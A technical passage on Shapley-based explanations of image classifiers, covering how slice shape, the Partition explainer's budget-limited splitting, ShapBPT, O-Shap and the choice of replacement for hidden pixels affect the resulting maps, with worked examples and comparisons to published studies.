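With 14 slices there are only 16,384 masks, so one can run the model on all of them and measure an estimate's error directly. Pelegrina and colleagues did this with ImageNet photographs and ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50. They used SLIC to form 14 slices, painted the hidden ones grey and recorded the probability of the class the network gave the intact photograph. They compared the exact Shapley values with estimates from different numbers of runs, repeating each estimate ten times.

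Their own estimator changes the formula that predicts the scores. Kernel SHAP's formula has one number for each slice, so it treats every effect of a combination as an error. The new formula also has a number for each combination of up to k slices. With k equal to 3, the fit can include the extra score that a head and a body produce together, so the errors are smaller and the result depends less on which masks were sampled. The authors prove that, for k up to 3, the method gives the exact Shapley values if it uses every mask, even when larger combinations also affect the score.

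On the ImageNet photographs, the version with k = 3 overtook Kernel SHAP and the other estimators once it had enough runs, and its error then fell faster than theirs. The paper shows this only as curves and doesn't state how many runs were saved. On tables of Titanic passengers and breast cancer patients, however, Kernel SHAP was better until the new method had enough runs to catch up. The paper concludes that no estimator is best everywhere.

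The gain is harder to get with more slices. At 14 slices the method has to fit 469 numbers: 14 for single slices, 91 for pairs and 364 for triples. At 50 slices it would have to fit 20,875, far more than the 1,000 runs in the VGG16 example could determine. Even without the triples there would be 1,275. The result is therefore good evidence for coarse maps, or for users who can run the model many more times, but not much help with the 50-slice example at 1,000 runs.

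### How the number and shape of slices change the map

In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) compared a 7×7 grid with SLIC set to 49 centres. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, and the networks AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They also varied how they chose the masks, how many they ran and how they turned the scores into values. The full comparison took nearly a billion model runs.

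Each map was judged by covering its photograph in steps, once starting with the areas rated least important and once starting with those rated most important. If the map is good, the class score should stay high for longer when the least important areas are covered first. The quality measure is the difference between the two average scores, in percentage points.

The shape of the slices affected the averages more than the rule for calculating the values did. SLIC did better than the grid with every rule. With values for whole slices and the same softened slice edges, switching from the grid to SLIC raised the average from 14.6 to 17.5 for the SHAP rule and from 15.0 to 17.4 for LIME. Among the four rules that the paper tested with all its ways of choosing masks, the averages with SLIC ranged only from 17.1 to 18.0.

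The number of runs mattered even more. With randomly chosen masks, the SHAP rule scored 6.8 with 50 runs, 22.3 with 400, and 24.0 with 4,000 or 8,000, depending on the network. The score at 50 runs is poor because a regression with 49 slices and a starting value has 50 unknowns, which leaves no extra runs to average out the errors. Going from 400 runs to several thousand added less than two points, which suggests that a few hundred runs are enough to rank 49 slices reasonably well. The score does not measure whether each value is accurate, because it depends only on the order of the areas.

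The SHAP figures come from a variant of Kernel SHAP. The paper's formula multiplies both the scores and the mask entries by the kernel weight before fitting, which in effect squares the weight, and it states no sum constraint. This matters little for comparing grid and SLIC, since SLIC also did better with the other rules, but it makes the paper a weak test of Kernel SHAP against LIME. Pihlgren and Främling point out that nobody knows whether maps that score higher on their measure are more useful to people.

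Ortiz and Boquien varied the number of slices more widely, but they used LIME and worked with galaxy spectra instead of photographs. They explained why a detector had flagged certain spectra as unusual. A spectrum is a curve of how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength, and its slices are stretches of that curve. Setting SLIC to at most 11, 111 and 943 segments produced 4, 54 and 1,058 segments. With 4, the weight in the explanation was spread over stretches too broad to isolate individual features. With 54, the explanation showed the unusual shape of the spectrum, and with 1,058 it was very noisy.

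They judged these results by eye on a single spectrum, so 54 is not a recommended number of segments for photographs. They attribute the noise to segments too small to capture meaningful changes in the light, but having too few altered spectra could be enough to cause it. Their standard setting was 5,000 altered spectra, which is about 93 for each of the 54 segments and fewer than five for each of the 1,058. In a separate test with 77 equal segments, 100 altered spectra gave unreliable weights and 5,000 gave a stable explanation. Testing whether small segments are a problem in themselves would require increasing the number of altered spectra along with the number of segments.

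The results on documents also mix the effect of the slices' shape with the effect of their number. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, slices drawn around blocks of text gave more consistent explanations than SLIC, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A plain 4×4 grid, which ignores the text, did even better at 0.98. Having few slices accounts for much of the advantage. With the text boxes kept and the rest of the page divided by a grid, consistency fell from 0.84 for a 4×4 grid to 0.62 for a 30×10 grid.

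A second test revealed the slices in order of importance and averaged the classifier's score over the steps. The text boxes scored 0.76, compared with 0.59 for the 4×4 grid and 0.37 for SLIC. Although the grid's explanations were the most repeatable, the text boxes were better at identifying the parts of the image that raised the classifier's score.

### Slices that contain both object and background

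Suppose SLIC puts the egret's head and the water behind it in one slice and the body in another. Every mask then shows or hides the head and the water together, so even with $2^{50}$ runs we could not determine how much each contributed.

In the earlier egret example, a slice that contains both the head and the water adds 0.60 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its value is 0.55. With separate slices, the head had 0.453 and the water only 0.083. The value of 0.55 is correct for the combined slice, but the water now appears as red as the head on the map. If the water instead lowered the score as much as the head raised it, the combined slice could appear pale even though both parts had a strong effect.

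Softening the borders does not solve this. Pihlgren and Främling also calculated a value for each pixel by blending the values of neighbouring slices near their edges, which raised the SHAP rule's average with SLIC from 17.5 to 18.3. The blending depends only on where the pixels are, so it makes the map smoother without adding information about whether the head or the water affected the score.

Badly placed borders can hide a cue that the classifier uses. Many of the scanned documents in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* carry identification codes that reveal their class, and earlier research found that classifiers lose accuracy when these codes are obscured. In 15 of the 60 documents examined, the text-box explanation ranked the code as the most important region. The SLIC explanation ranked it among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about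 39. This comparison somewhat favours the text boxes, because it includes only documents where they ranked the code first.

The codes may have ranked low because SLIC cut some of them into several pieces that had to share the credit, as it did in one of the paper's illustrated documents. This is more likely than the paper's explanation, which is that SLIC merges the small code with the background and so dilutes its importance. If the background had no effect on the score, the merged slice would keep the code's full value. Replacing slices with black may also have contributed, since covering a blank white background with black changes the page too.

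A reader who suspects a badly placed border can draw a new one by hand, for example between the head and the water, and run the explanation again. Making all the slices smaller also helps separate the object from the background, but it uses many model runs on areas such as empty sky. The Partition explainer and ShapBPT avoid some of these runs by subdividing only the regions that seem to matter.

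## Splitting regions under a budget: the Partition explainer

The Partition explainer divides the image into slices itself, so the user does not supply any. It keeps splitting blocks of the image until it has used up its evaluation budget, the number of masked images it may run the model on. The size of the slices on the finished map therefore depends on both the budget and the photograph.

### How the explainer chooses the next cut

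The procedure below follows an older copy of SHAP's source file *_partition.py*, where the default budget is 500 runs. SHAP's 2026 reference page lists the same internal routines, and the release notes from 2024 to May 2026 mention no change to the splitting rule.

1. Run the model on the fully hidden picture and on the intact one. The difference between the two scores is the total to divide up, and at first it all belongs to the whole picture.
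2. Cut the region in half across its longer side.
3. Run the model twice, showing one half the first time and the other half the second time. With the two scores already known, this gives four differences: what each half adds while the other is hidden, and what each half adds while the other is visible.
4. Put the four differences in a queue, each with half the weight of the region they came from.
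5. Take out the entry with the largest absolute score change multiplied by its weight, and split that region in the same way. If the user has asked for several classes, the largest change in any of them counts.
6. When the budget runs out, multiply each remaining entry's score change by its weight and spread the result evenly over the region's pixels.

The cut across the longer side comes from the description by Rashid and colleagues. (Their pseudocode orders the queue by weight alone, which would split the picture evenly. The library's code also uses the score change.)

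Each queue entry pairs a region with a choice of which other parts of the image are visible. The same region can therefore be in the queue twice, once with its neighbour visible and once with its neighbour hidden, and the explainer may split one entry without ever reaching the other.

Take the three-slice egret again, whose probability rises from 0.02 to 0.90, and suppose that the first cut happens to separate the bird from the water. The bird alone scores 0.80 and the water alone scores 0.06, so the queue looks like this:

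| Entry | Score change | Weight | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, with water visible | 0.84 | 1/2 | 0.42 |
| Bird, with water hidden | 0.78 | 1/2 | 0.39 |
| Water, with bird visible | 0.10 | 1/2 | 0.05 |
| Water, with bird hidden | 0.04 | 1/2 | 0.02 |

The explainer next splits the bird into head and body with the water visible, and then does the same with the water hidden. If the head has a fifth of the bird's pixels, stopping at different points gives these values:

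| Model runs | Head | Body | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.162 | 0.648 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.318 | 0.492 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

After four runs, the bird is one evenly coloured block with a value of 0.81. The head gets a fifth of that because it covers a fifth of the bird's area. After eight runs, the head has more credit than the body, and about five times as much per pixel. After six runs, part of the bird's credit has been divided by testing and part by area.

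The bird's total remains 0.81 throughout because the explainer had already tested the bird with and without the water. Further cuts only redistribute that total within the bird. A coarse map can therefore give the exact value of a block without showing which part of the block matters.

### Owen values and Winter values

If the budget never ran out, the explainer would arrive at a variant of the Shapley value in which the groups restrict the order of revealing. Once one member of a group has appeared, the rest of the group must follow before anything else does. Rashid and colleagues write this as a recursive formula, which they derived themselves because they could not find it in the published literature. For a region T, with a set Q of other regions already visible, the value of a pixel or slice i is

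$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1) & \text{if } T \text{ splits into } T_1 \text{ and } T_2\\[4pt] \dfrac{v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)}{|T|} & \text{if } T \text{ stays whole}\end{cases}$$

Here $T_1$ is the half that contains i, and |T| is the number of pixels in T, or 1 if we treat T as a single slice. The calculation starts with the whole picture as T and nothing visible. The first line averages the results with the other half hidden and with it visible, and the second line divides an unsplit region's credit evenly.

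If we group the egret's head with its body, the formula gives the head

$$\Omega_H=\tfrac14(0.48)+\tfrac14(0.40)+\tfrac14(0.56)+\tfrac14(0.40)=0.46$$

The Shapley formula uses the same four differences with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The weights are equal here because the grouping rules out the two orders in which the water comes between the head and the body. Other groupings rule out other orders:

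| Grouping | Head | Body | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head with body | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Body with water | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Head with water | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| None (Shapley value) | 0.453 | 0.343 | 0.083 |

The Shapley values in the last row are the averages of the three rows above.

A clear advantage of grouping is that a group always gets the credit it would have had as a single feature, which SHAP presents as a main attraction of the method. The water's Shapley value fell from 0.083 to 0.07 when the head and body became a single slice. When the head and body are grouped, the water gets 0.07 whether or not they are later separated. For a linear model, grouping makes no difference to the values.

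Grouping can affect the values much more than it does for this egret. Fulop's master's thesis on the Partition explainer, *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), gives an example with two interchangeable features. For a photograph, this could be a score that rises from 0 to 1 when the water and at least one of two egrets are visible. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the water and 1/6 for each egret. Grouping the two egrets changes these to 1/2 and 1/4, which Fulop considers closer to how such a model works.

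That argument depends on having the right groups, and a straight cut through a photograph can easily produce the wrong ones. Suppose the cut leaves one egret with the water and the other on its own. Then the water gets 3/4, the egret grouped with it gets 1/4, and the other egret gets nothing, although the model treats the two birds identically. Grouping weakens the symmetry axiom, which no longer guarantees equal values for equivalent slices in different groups.

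In SHAP, the results are called Owen values, after the game theorist Guillermo Owen. Fulop objects that they are a special case of Winter values. Owen's 1977 rule has one level of groups and allows every order within a group. Eyal Winter's 1989 extension allows groups within groups, which repeated halving creates. With eight slices, the Shapley value of one slice averages over 128 combinations of the other seven. The Owen value with two groups of four uses 16 of them, and the Winter value for a picture halved three times uses 8.

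Fulop is right about the name, although Rashid and colleagues note that Owen had briefly sketched the nested version himself. The name does not affect the map, but the explainer's values will generally differ from those of the standard two-level Owen formula when groups contain smaller groups. In June 2025, SHAP added a Coalition explainer based on Fulop's work. It lets users define their own nested groups, such as a bird made up of head, neck and body, without having to divide everything in two.

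Fulop's tests used tabular data, not images. On California house prices, with eight features, the grouped values were close to the exact Shapley values for most of the houses examined. Another test used a model that judged defendants by race alone but switched to a harmless rule when it detected artificially altered inputs. Kernel SHAP credited several other features, while the Partition explainer still gave race a large value. This result is not a reliable guide for photographs, because a picture with a blurred rectangle is easy to tell from an ordinary one.

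### What 500 runs can resolve

Each cut takes two runs and replaces one queue entry with four. If a(d) is the number of runs needed to split the entire picture d times, testing every setting, then

$$a(d)=4\,a(d-1)+2,\qquad a(0)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a(d)=\tfrac23\,(4^d-1)$$

Rashid and colleagues give this recurrence and conclude that the cost grows exponentially with d, as $4^d$. (Their printed solution has d − 1 in the exponent, which doesn't match the recurrence but leaves the rate of growth unchanged.) SHAP's reference page describes the cost as quadratic, which is the same result expressed in terms of the number of regions. Halving a picture d times produces $n = 2^d$ regions, so $4^d = n^2$.

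For a photograph of 224×224 pixels, ResNet50's standard input size, even splitting has these costs, including the two runs at the start:

| Rounds of halving | Blocks | Block size in pixels | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 56×112 | 44 |
| 4 | 16 | 56×56 | 172 |
| 5 | 32 | 28×56 | 684 |
| 6 | 64 | 28×28 | 2,732 |
| 7 | 128 | 14×28 | 10,924 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7×7 | 699,052 |

The default budget of 500 runs is enough to split an image into 16 equal blocks but not 32. The 5,000 runs in the detailed version of the bird tutorial would be enough for 64. Splitting the image into its 50,176 pixels would take about 1.7 billion runs, or roughly three weeks at 1,000 runs per second. So a finished map of a full-size photograph always contains blocks that the explainer never split.

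Real maps have smaller blocks than the table suggests because the explainer concentrates on regions that change the score. But each further cut around a single spot doubles the number of settings to test, so isolating one block after $d$ cuts takes $2(2^d-1)$ runs, which is 254 for a block of 14×28 pixels and 510 for one of 14×14. With the default budget, any detail finer than 14×28 therefore comes from only some of the settings in the formula. The explainer spreads the credit from the remaining settings over larger blocks.

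Another option, called fixed context in the code, needs fewer runs because it tests each half only with the other half hidden, or only with it visible. Each region then enters the queue once, so splitting a 224×224 picture completely would take about 100,000 runs. However, any effect that depends on both halves together stays with the larger region. If the explainer tests the bird and the water in the egret picture only with the other hidden, they get 0.78 and 0.04. The remaining 0.06 of the rise stays with the whole picture and is spread thinly and evenly across it.

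Repeating the run helps to check Kernel SHAP but is a poor test of the Partition explainer. The Partition explainer's code uses random numbers only to break ties in the queue, so a second run with the same settings will usually give the same map, including the same overly large blocks. Doubling the budget is a better test. If a dark red block then breaks up into one small red area and many pale ones, the first run used up its budget before it could split the block that far.

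### Which regions get the detail

The explainer chooses which region to split next by its total effect, so it can miss a region whose parts have opposite effects. If a block contains the egret's bill, which raises the score by 0.30, and a watermark, which lowers it by 0.30, the block's priority is zero. The explainer splits other regions instead, and the block stays pale. Increasing the budget may not help until it is much larger, because every region with even a small total effect is split first. Kernel SHAP with fixed slices would show both effects if a slice border happened to run between the bill and the watermark.

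The choice of classes also affects where the explainer cuts the image. Suppose the bill changes the egret probability by 0.20 and the flamingo probability by 0.02, a pink reflection in the water changes them by 0.03 and 0.30, and the two regions have equal weights in the queue. If the user asks only for the egret map, the explainer splits the bill first. If the user asks for both maps, it splits the reflection first, and the egret map has less detail around the bill, although the photograph, the model and the budget are the same.

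All the maps from one run share the same cuts, which are influenced most by the class whose scores change most. With probabilities, this will often be the top class, because a class whose probability never exceeds 0.01 can't change by more than that. Logits have no such limit, so a low-ranked class can determine many of the cuts. In SHAP's code, leaving the list of classes empty includes all of them, or 1,000 for an ImageNet model. A user who cares mainly about the egret should request only that class, and anyone comparing egret maps of different photographs should use the same list of classes for each.

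Batch size has a similar but smaller effect. To save time, the explainer can take several entries from the queue and run their masked images together. With a batch of 50 images, it takes up to 25 entries before it has results for any of them, so some runs go to regions it would have skipped if it had processed the entries one at a time.

### ShapBPT: cuts that follow colour

Straight cuts rarely match the outline of a bird, and each extra cut needed to reach the outline doubles the computation for that spot. Rashid and colleagues' method, ShapBPT, keeps the queue and the recursive formula but changes where the cuts can fall. Before running the classifier, it builds a binary partition tree from the colours in the photograph.

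The tree grows from the bottom up. Every pixel starts as its own region, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance, until the whole picture is one region. The explainer then goes through the merges in reverse, from the whole picture downwards, so its first cut undoes the last merge. The distance between two regions is

$$\text{dist}=\text{clr}^2\cdot\text{area}\cdot\sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

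where all three quantities describe the region that the merge would create. To get clr², one takes the range from the lowest to the highest value in each of the three colour channels, squares the three ranges and adds them. If a merge of white feathers with more white feathers has a range of 10 in each channel, clr² is 300. If a merge of white feathers with dark water has a range of 180, it is 97,200. The neck will therefore usually merge with the rest of the bird long before it merges with the water. The area term prevents one region from swallowing its neighbours one by one, which would make the tree lopsided, and the perimeter term favours compact shapes.

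Rashid and colleagues tested the formula by removing terms, using 100 photographs and 100 runs for each. They measured how well the maps matched hand-drawn outlines of the objects using intersection over union, which is the area shared by the highlighted region and the outline, divided by the area that either covers. The best overlap fell by 24% without the colour term and by 4% without the perimeter term. Because the method relies mostly on colour, it should have the same trouble as SLIC separating a white egret from a white sky.

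The main comparison covers seven experiments:

| Experiment | Images | Model |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | ImageNet photographs | ResNet50 |
| E2 | The same photographs | An artificial linear model |
| E3 | ImageNet photographs | Swin, a vision transformer |
| E4 | Everyday scenes (MS-COCO) | YOLO11s, an object detector |
| E5 | Faces (CelebA) | A small network that detects brown hair and glasses |
| E6 | Hazelnuts, some of them damaged (MVTec) | A detector of anomalies |
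| E7 | ImageNet photographs | ViT-Base16, a vision transformer |

The experiments tested ShapBPT, the Partition explainer and LIME with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs. Two scores measured overlap with the object, and two measured how the model's output changed as pixels appeared or disappeared, starting with the most important. Averaged over the experiments, ShapBPT did better than the Partition explainer on all four scores, but there were exceptions in individual experiments. On ResNet50, for example, the Partition explainer was slightly better when the important pixels appeared first, and ShapBPT was better when they disappeared first.

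E2 is the most informative experiment about the cuts. Its artificial model outputs the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible, so the correct values are known. Every pixel of the object has the same positive value, and every other pixel has zero. Since the model is linear, grouping cannot distort the values, and the only source of error is blocks that straddle the object's outline. ShapBPT beat the Partition explainer at each of the three budgets. In a follow-up with 100 to 2,000 runs, the Partition explainer needed far more runs to reach similar scores.

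This is good evidence that colour-based cuts find outlines faster, but weaker evidence about real classifiers, which may rely on a bill or a patch of water rather than the whole outline. Overlap with the object also does not by itself show that a map is faithful to the model. The paper's significance tests show only that the average scores of up to 14 methods are not all equal. They don't compare ShapBPT and the Partition explainer directly.

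The paper also reports a survey of twenty graduate students with some background in machine learning. For each of four pictures (a butterfly, a ladybug, a street sign and a bench), the students ranked four unlabelled maps by how helpful they were for understanding the model's prediction. One map came from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients inside the network to produce a blurred heat map. The explainers that hide parts of the image each had 1,000 runs.

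| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Partition explainer | 6% | 3.24 |

The Partition explainer came last in 38 of the 80 rankings. Its difference from ShapBPT would be very unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.00008), but the differences between ShapBPT and both Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) are not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Rashid and colleagues call the study small and preliminary. The 80 rankings come from only 20 people and four pictures, so they are weaker evidence than 80 independent rankings would be.

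Participants said they liked the ShapBPT maps because they were crisp and had little noise. They had no way of knowing which map was correct, so the study measures how convincing a map looks. A map that follows the edge of a butterfly may look convincing even if the classifier mostly used the flower underneath. Still, the result is a concern for the library's default, since readers who find its rectangles unhelpful may not study them closely enough to learn from them.

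### O-Shap: cuts that follow the model's scores

Regions grouped by colour may not match what the classifier treats as a unit. O-Shap, a method by Zhou and colleagues, groups regions by the classifier's scores instead. It first outlines small segments with Canny edge detection, which finds sharp changes in brightness. It then runs the model on each segment alone, with everything else replaced by an average value, and merges neighbours that get similar scores. Repeating this produces four or five levels of groups, and O-Shap applies the Owen formula to them.

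The merging is meant to satisfy a condition called the positive T-property, which requires that if the model recognises a class in a small region, it also recognises that class in every larger region of the hierarchy that contains it. Straight cuts can violate this condition. For example, the model may recognise a dog in a block that contains only the dog's face, but not in the larger block around it, because that block contains too much clutter. Zhou and colleagues argue that such groups make the values unstable or misleading, and they offer a proof that their hierarchy avoids the problem.

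The proof assumes that a merged region's score is the average of its parts' scores, which is not generally true of neural networks. In the egret example, the head alone scores 0.50 and the body alone 0.40, but together they score 0.80, well above the average of 0.45. The error is harmless here, but a merged region can also score below all its parts. The T-property is also sometimes impossible to satisfy. Every hierarchy ends with the whole photograph, so if the model recognizes a crane in one patch but not in the whole photograph, no hierarchy that includes that patch can have the property. It is better treated as a sensible aim for choosing groups than as a requirement, since the values add up correctly with any nested groups.

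Zhou and colleagues tested O-Shap on ResNet50 with ImageNet photographs whose objects have hand-drawn outlines. Its average overlap with the object was 0.34, compared with 0.28 for a baseline that they call SHAP, and it took 2.5 seconds per image instead of 3.7. But O-Shap did worse on a measure based on the rectangle around the object, scoring 0.47 compared with 0.61.

These figures give little evidence about whether O-Shap improves on the Partition explainer, because the SHAP baseline uses no segmentation. The paper compares O-Shap with straight-cut groups only in example pictures, where O-Shap's maps are more concentrated on the object, and it does not compare O-Shap with ShapBPT. A fair test would give all three methods the same total number of model runs, including the runs O-Shap uses to build its groups.

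## What replaces a hidden slice

A convolutional network such as ResNet50 slides small filters across the whole image and cannot skip a region, so hiding a slice means replacing its pixels with others. A SHAP value therefore measures the effect of a slice relative to its replacement. A different replacement can change both the colours on the map and the sum of the SHAP values.

### The available replacements

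SHAP's image masker can fill a hidden slice with a fixed colour, a blur, or the output of one of two inpainting algorithms, Telea and Navier–Stokes. Researchers also use pieces of other photographs or content from a generative model.

| Replacement | What it leaves of the hidden slice | What it adds | What the base value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed colour | Its outline | Sharp edges and flat patches | Score of a blank rectangle, the same for every photograph |
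| The photograph's average colour | Its outline and a trace of its colour | Sharp edges and flat patches | Score of a blank rectangle in that colour |
| Blur | Large shapes and colours | Soft patches | Score of the blurred photograph |
| Telea or Navier–Stokes | Only what the surroundings reveal | Smears of nearby colours | Depends on the software |
| Pieces of other photographs | Its outline | Sharp edges and unrelated objects | Average score of the other photographs |
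| Generative fill | Only what the surroundings reveal | New textures, sometimes new objects | Average score of whatever the generator draws unaided |

A fixed colour is simple but not necessarily neutral. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) fed images consisting entirely of a replacement to a version of ResNet50, which confidently assigned classes to several of them. On a map for one of those classes, the base value is high, and a slice can appear blue just because it covers some of the replacement. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) raises the same doubt about medical images, where it is unclear which colour would be neutral.

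Even filling a hidden slice with zeros is ambiguous, because many networks first subtract ImageNet's average colour from every pixel. The slice becomes black if the zeros are filled in before that step and medium grey if they are filled in afterwards.

A blur adds fewer edges but leaves much of the evidence in place. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 whole photographs with a radius of 10 pixels, and the correct class still had an average probability of 0.32. If the intact photograph scores 0.90 and the blurred one 0.32, the values of the slices sum to only 0.58. Evidence that survives the blur, such as a large white shape on dark water, is present in every masked copy, so it adds nothing to any slice's value. A wider blur removes more of this evidence.

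The two inpainting algorithms come from OpenCV, an image-processing library. According to PyImageSearch, a tutorial site, they are based on papers by Telea (2004) and by Bertalmío and colleagues (2001). Telea's algorithm works inwards from the edge of the hidden area and gives each pixel a weighted average of the known pixels around it. OpenCV suggests using its inpainting function to remove dust and scratches from scanned photographs.

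Hidden slices are much larger than scratches. Ultralytics, a software company, tried Telea's algorithm on two areas of about 18,000 pixels in one picture. The average error was 9.1 grey levels for thin scratches and 36.5 for a solid block whose centre was 67 pixels from the nearest known pixel. One picture is weak evidence for the exact figures, but the Partition explainer's first cut is even harder to fill. It hides half of a 224×224 photograph, which leaves some pixels 112 pixels from anything visible and produces a broad smear of colour.

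When every slice is hidden, inpainting has nothing to copy from, so the software needs a fallback, such as a blank rectangle in the photograph's average colour. SHAP's reference page does not specify one. The fallback affects every value on the map because the score of the fully hidden picture is the base value. Unlike later slices, the first slice revealed also gets credit for replacing the fallback. If that slice is white, for example, revealing it can turn a blank grey picture into a smear of white, and the slice gets credit for the whole change. Users can see the fallback by running the masker with every slice hidden.

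Filling hidden slices with pieces of other photographs gives the base value its most natural meaning. When every slice is hidden, the model scores a set of unrelated photographs, so the base value is their average egret probability, which should be close to the share of them that show egrets. The drawback is that averaging over 100 photographs takes 100 model runs for each mask.

### A white egret on a white replacement

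A slice that has the same colour as its replacement gets a value of zero, however much the model relies on it. Suppose the egret's body is pure white and the explainer paints hidden slices white. Hiding the body then doesn't change the image, so its marginal contribution to every coalition is zero.

The missing credit goes to other slices. In the earlier example with head, body and water, the values were 0.453, 0.343 and 0.083. If the replacement is white, two scores change, and the others are assumed to stay the same. With only the water visible, the probability is 0.50, the earlier score for body and water together, because the white body still stands out against the water. With only the body visible, the picture is entirely white and scores 0.02.

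| Visible slices | none, or B | H, or H and B | W, or B and W | H and W, or all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egret probability | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The head and the water now get 0.44 each, and the body gets 0. The water has more than five times its earlier value because revealing it also reveals the outline of the bird. The calculation is still exact and the values still add up to 0.88, so the reader can't detect this problem from the values alone.

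This can happen with any replacement that resembles part of the picture. Sridhar, Xue and Wong, whose study of brain scans appears below, blacked out the patches they hid, and some of their scans already had black patches. Inpainting has the same effect in large uniform areas. If the explainer hides one patch of snow, the algorithm fills it with more snow and the score stays the same, even if the model relies on snow.

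### How classifiers react to masked pictures

Photographs with dozens of black or grey patches are unlike the images most classifiers were trained on. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting distortion missingness bias. They divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 16×16-pixel patches and removed the patches step by step, painting them black for ResNet-50 and leaving them out for ViT-S, a small vision transformer. Patches can be left out because a vision transformer converts each one into a separate unit, called a token, and its later layers accept any number of tokens.

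ResNet-50's predictions already had little to do with the photographs when a quarter of the patches were black. When half were black, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. They changed quickly even when the least prominent patches, usually background, were blacked out first. ViT-S mostly kept its original prediction or switched to a related class.

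Jain and colleagues found the same pattern with other flat colours, with several other convolutional networks, and with SLIC slices in place of square patches. Blurring reduced the bias but did not remove it. The bias was also smaller with very large patches, so maps made from a few big slices may be less affected.

Agarwal and Nguyen had noticed a similar effect in 2019. They collected 100,000 greyed-out copies that LIME made from 200 photographs. ResNet-50's top label was jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom) for about 20.5% of the copies.

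In a SHAP map, missingness bias can spread credit over slices that the model does not use. If the egret probability depended only on how many slices are visible, all slices would be interchangeable, and by the symmetry axiom a rise of 0.90 across 50 slices would give each of them 0.018, including the empty sky. Real networks are less extreme, but any share of the score that depends on the amount of masking spreads out in the same way. A map for "crossword puzzle" would show the reverse, with blue slices all over the picture, because revealing any slice breaks up the pattern.

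Jain and colleagues also tested how much explanations depend on the replacement. They ran LIME with eight colours, each with red, green and blue at either zero or full strength, and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the agreement was almost as low as for random explanations. Some of the disagreement may be sampling error, because LIME used 1,000 masks for 196 patches, or about five per patch. For ViT-S with patches left out, the agreement was perfect because no colour was involved. Leaving patches out removes one source of error, but this agreement doesn't show that the explanations are correct.

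Two remedies change the model instead of the replacement. The first is to train the classifier on masked images. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out at random, which greatly reduced the bias. However, a map of the retrained network does not explain the original, so this remedy works best for someone who is still building a classifier and can deploy the version trained on masked images.

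The second remedy is a correction to the model's outputs, which Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, call MCal. They found that a vision transformer trained on brain scans recognised a tumour in the intact picture but switched to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas, with the tumour still in view. Using a transformer is therefore only a partial protection if the explainer blacks out patches. In Jain and colleagues' tests, ViT-S with blacked-out patches showed much less missingness bias than ResNet-50, but more than when they left the patches out. MCal takes the logits z of a masked picture and replaces them with

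$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where W is a matrix and b a list of offsets. It chooses both so that the corrected prediction for the masked picture matches the model's own prediction for the intact one.

On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP did better with corrected outputs on sufficiency, which tests whether the top-ranked regions alone preserve the model's confidence. Some of that gain may come from MCal's design, since its purpose is to preserve the original prediction when parts of the picture are missing. If the maps are made from logits and one correction applies to all masks, then by the linearity axiom each slice's corrected value for a class is just a weighted sum of its uncorrected values for all the classes. The weights come from W, and b cancels out. The effect on maps made from probabilities is less simple.

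Sridhar and colleagues reduce bias further by fitting a separate correction for each level of masking. This creates a problem for SHAP, because revealing one slice can move a picture from one correction to the next, and the slice's value then includes the effect of that switch. The method is also harder to fit with many classes. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, W and b contain 1,001,000 numbers, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that such large corrections can fit the training examples without working on new ones.

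### Generative fills

A generative inpainter is meant to avoid odd-looking pictures by filling a gap with content that could plausibly be there. Agarwal and Nguyen used DeepFill, a neural network trained on the same photographs as the classifier. In their first test, they outlined the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, replaced it in four ways, and measured how often another network, Inception-v3, still named the right bird.

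| Replacement for the bird | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| DeepFill | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

A bird filled in with grey keeps its silhouette, which helps to explain why the network could still classify some of these birds correctly. DeepFill removes the silhouette, although the background may still indicate the species. Random noise removed the most evidence but produced the least natural pictures, so a more natural replacement doesn't necessarily remove more evidence.

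The main benefit of realistic fills is that the score changes less when the explainer hides something irrelevant. In one photograph of a freight car, greying out part of the car lowered the probability of the class from 0.832 to 0.391, but greying out the background instead, with the car still visible, lowered it to 0.003. Across 1,000 photographs, covering a square outside the object changed the probability by an average of 0.09 with grey and 0.04 with DeepFill. LIME maps also agreed better across random seeds with DeepFill than with grey, except on photographs of birds and of medium-sized objects, where grey was more consistent.

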